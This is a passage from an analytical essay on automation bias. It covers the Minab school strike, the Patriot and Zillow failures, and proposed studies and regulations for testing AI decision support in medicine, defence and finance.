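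Both accounts can be true. An old record could have entered Maven, Maven could have presented it as a recommended target, and staff could have accepted it because they trusted the system. The accounts differ mostly in which step they emphasise, and people have reasons to prefer one or the other, since blaming analysts protects an expensive programme and blaming the software may protect the officers who used it.

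Knowing where the recommendation came from would separate them. If Maven's algorithms picked out the school from images and other data, the software made a new mistake. If Maven only ranked an entry that analysts had put in the database years earlier, it passed on an old mistake, perhaps making the entry look more current than it was. The second seems more likely, because Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Maven's logs should show which happened, and perhaps what the staff saw on their screens and for how long.

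Defense One draws a stronger conclusion from the strike, that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can check it. The speed and the failure to check are both well documented, but the claim that one caused the other is an inference. Nobody had corrected the wrong record during years of slow peacetime work before the fast system used it, so speed can explain at most why a last check failed.

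The Pentagon had not published its findings as of 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that, according to three sources, leaders had held off on ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes pressure from Congress that same week. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility within a month.

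### What the three failures have in common

| | Patriot | Zillow | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Generic missile criteria and no reply from the Tornado's transponder | Past sales, in a market that was changing direction | A site record at least ten years out of date |
| Time | About one minute for the Tornado | Months to resell a home, but about 105 purchases a day | Years on a list, then over 1,000 targets struck in a day |
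| Checking | A crew trained to trust the system and cut off from headquarters | Analysts reportedly discouraged from questioning prices | Several reviews that relied on the same record |
| Pressure on the organisation | A battery in action before its equipment had arrived | Competition with Opendoor | Wartime tempo and staff cuts |
| Accountability | Official findings published within two years | Losses reported within weeks, as the law requires of listed companies | Official findings unpublished after nearly eight months |

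In all three cases, the software used information that no longer matched the situation, and the people using it couldn't or didn't check other information. Seconds mattered only in the Patriot case. Zillow and the US military had time to check individual cases but had set a pace that left few people to do it. An experiment with a countdown on each decision would miss this kind of pressure, which comes from the number of decisions an organisation takes on and the number of people it employs to review them.

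Standard tests of the software would also have missed most of what went wrong. A test of how well it recognises buildings in photographs, for example, would not have shown that an analyst's note was in the wrong database. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that evaluations of language models reveal little about how the models perform in hurried, hierarchical settings such as military operations, or about how people rely on them under stress.

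The resemblance between these three failures supports only limited conclusions, because they were chosen for being well known and there must be many cases in which trusting the software worked out well. Patriot crews who trusted their system destroyed real missiles, and someone who studied only those engagements could conclude that crews should trust it more.

### "A human made the decision"

EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. US policy makes this likely. Global Security Review points out that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review it and commanders have the final authority under Army doctrine, so targeting remains a human process.

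This is a good answer to the claim that a machine chose by itself to bomb a school. It also matters for responsibility, because officers who could blame Maven for a bad strike would have less reason to check its output, and nobody can discipline software. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general quoted by Task & Purpose, says the critical distinction is between AI that supports decisions to strike and AI that controls them.

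But knowing who approved a strike doesn't explain why they approved it. An officer makes a decision whether they spend half an hour comparing new images with the file or glance at a recommendation and click. ARI notes that US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining judgement, so an operator can comply by scanning a recommendation and authorising it. Just Security cites reports that Israeli operators often treated the output of Lavender, an AI targeting system, as though a person had made the decision. Deptula's distinction doesn't help much in such cases, because AI that formally only supports the decision may largely determine it.

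Human approval did not prevent the Patriot or Zillow failures. A Patriot operator fired on the Tornado with a wrong classification on the screen and a minute to think, while people at Zillow reportedly overruled the model and increased the losses. Approval is only as good as the information, time and freedom to refuse that people have when they give it.

Fault for the Minab strike would be easier to judge if the Pentagon disclosed who looked at the site in the last two days before the strike, for how long, and whether they saw the date of the record or any information from outside the database it came from. It would also help to know whether anyone on the team had recently rejected a target that Maven recommended, and what happened afterward. If a reviewer had recent evidence of a school and ignored it, the fault lies mainly with that person, but if the reviewer saw only an old entry on a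 modern screen, most of the fault lies with those who designed the process and decided how many people to assign to it.

A bipartisan House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would require a human to oversee or approve lethal strikes that use AI, and commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would add a check, but it might not have prevented the strike on the school, because the official target database is itself a non-AI source and it listed the building as a military facility. If analysts had put the site on the list years earlier, a lawyer might also argue that the rule didn't apply because the target wasn't AI-generated. A requirement to check every fixed target against recent evidence from outside the database would apply whether a person or a program had proposed the target.

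## The studies that medicine, defence and finance still need

Before relying on an AI system, a hospital, army or bank can check for many of the faults that investigators usually look for only after people have died or lost money. If it runs the cheapest studies first, it can rule out some bad systems before paying for expensive studies.

| Study | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated and reworded tests | Whether the advice changes when nothing relevant has changed | Experts' time to agree on the right answers |
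| Silent running beside real decisions | How often the advice is right on the organisation's own cases | A connection to live records, and weeks or months of checking |
| Exercises with staff | Whether people catch wrong advice, both calm and hurried | Hours away from normal work |
| Staged or randomised introduction | Whether outcomes improve | Many cases, long follow-up, and a wait for some users |
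| Monitoring with incident and near-miss reports | Rare failures, and changes after the introduction | Permanent staff and regular audits |

A system that recommends drug doses or military targets probably needs all five, but software that only moves a scan up a radiologist's queue may not.

### Repeated tests and silent running

A hospital could collect 200 difficult cases, word each in five ways and run every wording five times. The 5,000 responses would cost about $200 at the $0.04 per patient that Penda's assistant cost to run. Most of the expense would be the time doctors spend agreeing on the right answers, which the hospital could reuse to test every later version of the software.

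In silent running, the software receives live cases and stores its advice without showing it to staff, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's sepsis model. If an emergency department scans 50 heads a day and 1% show bleeding, software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would raise about three alarms a day, and 15% of them would be right. Measuring that 15% to within 5 percentage points would take about 200 alarms, or ten weeks. About 35 patients would have a bleed in that time, enough to measure the software's sensitivity only to within about 10 percentage points.

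Silent running can also reveal practical faults, such as missing data or slow answers at busy times. Penda noticed its assistant's slowdown only after launch, and a silent run at full volume would probably have revealed it earlier. Traders can run a similar test by recording the software's recommended trades without placing them.

Hiding the advice creates an ethical problem, because the software may flag a bleed that the doctors have missed. A clinician outside the treating team could review serious alarms each day and warn the doctors when necessary. Each warning would slightly change the outcomes the hospital is trying to measure, but that is better than letting a patient die.

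### A two-by-two experiment on hurry and wrong advice

The errors from silent running are good material for an exercise, because the system made them itself on local cases. Researchers can randomly assign staff to a calm or a hurried session and give everyone a mix of right and wrong advice. The hurried group could have twice as many cases waiting and regular interruptions, instead of a countdown beside each case. Each case should come with right advice for some staff and wrong advice for others, so that differences in difficulty between cases can't explain the result.

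The experiment then has four conditions. These acceptance rates are invented:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 50% |
| Hurried | 95% | 70% |

The main outcome is how often people accept wrong advice, and the acceptance rate for correct advice shows whether they underuse the system. Other useful measures are the accuracy of the final decision, the harm each error would do, the time taken, and whether people opened the evidence that contradicted the advice.

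Let p₁ and p₂ be the acceptance rates for wrong advice in the calm and hurried groups. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. By those standards, the number of independent decisions about wrong advice that each group needs is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 50% to 70%, this is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04, or 91 decisions.

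One person can make several of these decisions, but they won't be fully independent, because some people are more trusting than others. If everyone gets 20 cases, four of them with wrong advice, and the correlation between a person's decisions is 0.2, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs about 146 decisions from 37 people. At two hours each, the 74 people in the whole experiment would spend 148 hours, or roughly a month of one clinician's work.

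A more realistic error rate requires a larger experiment. If only one case in 20 has wrong advice, each person contributes one useful decision and the experiment needs 182 people. Smaller effects also take more data to detect. A rise from 50% to 60% would require about 385 independent decisions in each group. The wrong advice should also come from many different cases.

Researchers may also want to know whether time pressure makes people worse at telling good advice from bad, or just more willing to accept any advice. In the table, time pressure raises acceptance of wrong advice by 20 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by 5. Detecting that 15-point difference would take about 210 independent decisions in each of the four conditions.

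Even a clear rise in mistakes from 50% to 70% wouldn't prove that the AI did more harm under pressure. Suppose 15% of calm people and 30% of hurried people would make the same mistakes without any advice. The advice then accounts for 35 points in the calm group and 40 in the hurried group, so 15 of the 20 extra points come from hurry itself. To separate the two effects, researchers need two more groups that work without advice, one calm and one hurried.

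Recruiting enough staff is often the hardest part of these studies. Ohio State University researchers recruited 462 participants by linking their experiment to a course, and a hospital could similarly build the experiment into annual training. The researchers have also published the code for their test software.

### Staged introduction and monitoring

An organisation can introduce a system at its sites in random order. With twelve clinics, a lottery could pick three to start each month, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison. Every clinic would have the system by the fourth month, which is easier to justify than a trial in which half never get it. Researchers would have to adjust for the time of year, because later months would have more clinics using AI and perhaps also more flu. If the outcome takes a year to appear, the groups would have to start further apart.

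Monitoring has to continue after a trial, since even a large one can miss rare failures. Staff should report near misses (errors caught in time) as well as actual harm. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes that independent boards investigate every AI-related failure and that after-action reports also cover cases where AI worked. Reports need to include the successes because a warning sign that appears before every failure may also appear before most successes.

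Reports alone will miss many of the worst errors, since nobody reports wrong advice that everyone believed. The organisation also needs to audit a random sample of decisions. If the auditors find 20 errors and staff had reported only four of them, staff are probably reporting about a fifth of the errors that an audit can detect. Reports and audits are useful only if the software records which version produced the advice and what the user saw.

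### Medicine: rare harm and general-purpose tools

Suppose a serious harm affects 1 in 1,000 patients, and researchers want to know whether AI advice raises that to 1.5 in 1,000. They would need about 78,000 patients in each group, according to the sample-size formula. Making the same allowance as the Kenyan trial for patients who share a clinician brings the total to about 235,000, or 24 times as many as that trial enrolled.

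Phoning so many patients would be impractical, so a trial of this size would have to rely on events that health systems already record, such as deaths and unplanned admissions. It would also have to randomise clinicians across many hospitals. There are enough users, since more than 700,000 US clinicians used OpenEvidence in June 2026. Linking each clinician's access to AI with their patients' outcomes would be harder.

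Trials of a general-purpose tool also need to measure different outcomes from trials of a cancer detector, because the tool's advice makes no difference in most visits. Suppose treatment fails in 2% of all visits, and the software seriously objects to the clinician's plan in one visit in 20. Among those visits, treatment fails in 8%. If the advice halves that 8%, the overall failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.8%. A trial would need about 73,000 visits in each group to detect this. Comparing only the visits with a serious objection would take about 550 in each group, which the software would find among 11,000 visits per group.

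This method requires the software to run in both groups but stay hidden in one, as it did in Penda's earlier study. The flagged visits in the two groups must also be comparable. Clinicians with Penda's assistant gradually triggered fewer red alerts, so the visits that still triggered one were probably no longer comparable with those in the other group. Researchers could reduce this problem by selecting visits using information recorded before the clinician makes a plan, such as symptoms and vital signs.

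Medical studies could also follow conditions such as sepsis, stroke and meningitis, in which a wrong decision often becomes obvious within days. They would have to count unnecessary tests, drugs and referrals too, so that software can't score well by sending everyone to hospital.

US rules require little of this evidence. Decision-support software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

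- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace it.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its advice.

In its guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA wrote that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the last condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours therefore remains a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a similar program that predicts future risk without that short deadline. It hasn't defined when a decision counts as time-critical, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support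 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

For exempt software, the FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their own patients, and says some developers may need to test usability. These recommendations aren't binding, and they don't include a randomised trial or a measurement of how often doctors follow wrong advice. Makers of regulated devices must give the FDA evidence, but many need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By January 2026, the agency had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical tools, according to Handler.

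The European Union's AI Act addresses the user more directly. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

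Even then, a provider may be able to comply without measuring how often users accept wrong advice, because the duty concerns awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a doctor thirty seconds per alert can cause automation bias even if the manual includes a warning about it.

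### Defence: seeded errors and independent testers

An army can plant errors in an exercise, since it can't randomise real strikes. Testers could copy a realistic target list and change some entries, for example by listing a school as the barracks it used to be. Teams would review the list at 20 targets an hour or at 100, with and without AI. The list would also need valid targets, because otherwise a team could do well by rejecting everything. If a team caught all of 60 planted errors, the 3/n rule would put its miss rate for similar errors below 5%.

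Such an exercise could also show whether a second reviewer catches errors the first missed. If not, a new source of information would probably help more than a third reviewer. The Ohio State researchers recommend that software show people where it does not match the real situation. Testers could try this by showing half the teams the age of each record.

US military policy already includes some of these ideas. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for AI systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, directs testers to keep some test data hidden from developers, include unfamiliar conditions, evaluate people and software together, and continue testing as the software is updated. But the manual excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it doesn't cover language models like the one the military added to Maven.

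Methods for testing how people work with AI systems are also incomplete. In February 2025, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommended testing "calibrated trust", meaning that people trust a system about as much as it deserves. Seven months later, the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledged that its measures of how people and autonomous systems work together were not yet comprehensive or mature.

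The Pentagon has also cut the number of independent testers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to The Washington Times (2025). The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee that year. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes.

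A separate office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department counted 378 uses of AI at the time, according to the GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, set a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, possibly including parts of the test manual. The memo also calls for continuous field experiments and measures of each system's effect on missions. These could produce useful evidence if independent testers designed the comparisons,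 but usage figures and favourable feedback from operators would not be enough.

Secrecy limits what testers can publish, because an enemy who reads that software misses tanks in snow learns when to attack. But the test office still releases a public summary of its work, most recently DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), although Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a 2021 news report that DOT&E planned to restrict information on weapons programmes. For a targeting exercise, the Pentagon could publish the number of seeded civilian sites, the share that teams caught, the pace of work and the software version. It could keep the sensors, locations and detailed failure conditions in a classified annex for Congress.

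### Finance: invented crises and shared mistakes

A replay of the 2008 or 2020 crash would partly test a language model's recall of its training data. A better exercise would use invented companies and a new chain of events, with simulated prices that respond to the participants' trades. Traders would work with AI advice under their normal limits, and in some sessions the organisers would give the software old prices or a false news report. Nobody knows exactly how far prices would fall if everyone sold at once, so the organisers should repeat the exercise with several estimates of that fall.

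Testing one firm at a time can miss a danger that appears only when many firms use the same model. For example, ten banks might each use a system with a 5% chance of a serious pricing error on a given day. If the errors are independent, at least five banks will make one on the same day about once in 16,000 days. If all ten rely on one model and always err together, this will happen about once in 20 days, even though each bank's own error rate is the same.

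Shared errors can also make each other worse. If ten systems wrongly recommend selling the same bond, the sales lower its price, and the systems may treat the lower price as confirmation. Using models from different suppliers should help, but perhaps less than expected, because the models are trained on much of the same text. The risk also depends on each bank's data, instructions and traders, so counting how many banks use a model isn't enough to measure it.

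A financial supervisor could measure how firms' use of the same AI model affects market prices by giving 20 firms the same invented crisis at once. Each firm would submit the trades its staff and software chose, and the supervisor would combine them to calculate the next day's simulated prices. The supervisor could then repeat the exercise with some firms using a different model to see how much the shared model affected prices. The firms would have to reveal trading decisions they normally keep secret, so the supervisor should publish only combined results.

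US bank supervisors recommend some relevant checks but don't require this kind of exercise. In April 2026, they replaced most of their earlier guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They advise banks to validate models, usually before first use, to compare outputs with what happened, and to keep monitoring. This advice also covers models bought from suppliers. The supervisors also recommend review by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed, which Zillow's pricing analysts reportedly lacked.

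However, the guidance excludes generative AI and agents. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They also advise each bank to consider whether several of its models could fail together because they share data or assumptions, but a bank can't check its rivals' models in this way.

The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which supervises national banks. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. In the EU, AI for decisions about credit and insurance is among the stand-alone systems that must meet the high-risk rules from December 2027.

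### When the model changes before the trial ends

The strongest objection to these studies is that they take too long. The Kenyan trial's model was outdated before the results appeared, and a hospital that waits for a trial of today's model will have the same problem. People may also die during the delay. If AI advice would prevent five deaths per 100,000 patients, a hospital system with a million patients a year would have 50 preventable deaths if it waited a year. Hegseth makes the military version of this argument in his memo, which says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

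If the advice instead causes five deaths per 100,000, immediate use leads to 50 more deaths a year, and without a comparison group nobody may notice. The argument for immediate use is therefore strongest where there is already good reason to expect a benefit and the alternative is poor. A rural clinic with no doctor could reasonably accept weaker evidence than a teaching hospital. An army under attack may have to as well, though armies can gather evidence through exercises in peacetime.

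Testing the workflow rather than a single model can help keep a trial's results relevant as models change. The trial can hold constant when the advice appears, who has to respond and who checks the response, while allowing model updates under rules agreed in advance. Many findings about how people behave should then still hold after an update. For example, some of Penda's advice arrived when the patient was already leaving, and a better model would not have changed that. Findings about trust are less likely to hold, because users may check less carefully as errors become rarer.

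The organisation would then re-test each update. It could run its collection of difficult cases through the new version overnight, then run that version silently beside the old one for two weeks. If the two versions disagreed on 4% of 5,000 cases, experts would have to review only 200. This comparison would miss errors that both versions share, but the update wouldn't have introduced those. Staff would need a new exercise only if the new version made different kinds of mistakes. An organisation with its cases and reviewers ready could probably finish all this within the Pentagon's 30 days.

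Regulators also have to decide when an update becomes a new product. Under the EU's rules, according to Cooley, a high-risk system already on sale before the deadline can stay on the market without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. If replacing the language model in a product doesn't count as a significant change, a supplier could keep the exemption for software that gives quite different advice.

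Introducing AI decision support at sites in random order also needn't cause much delay. Few organisations can train all their staff in one week, so some sites will have to wait anyway, and choosing them by lottery costs almost nothing.

None of this can show that one short-lived version is free of rare harm. Few health systems will treat 235,000 patients with and without a model that is in use for only three months. Researchers can combine patients across versions, but a dangerous version could then go unnoticed if the others are good. If four versions each cover a quarter of the patients, the trial would have much less power to detect a problem with any one of them. For the most serious rare errors, hospitals would therefore still depend on safeguards that work whichever version is running, such as a pharmacist who checks the dose without seeing the AI's advice.
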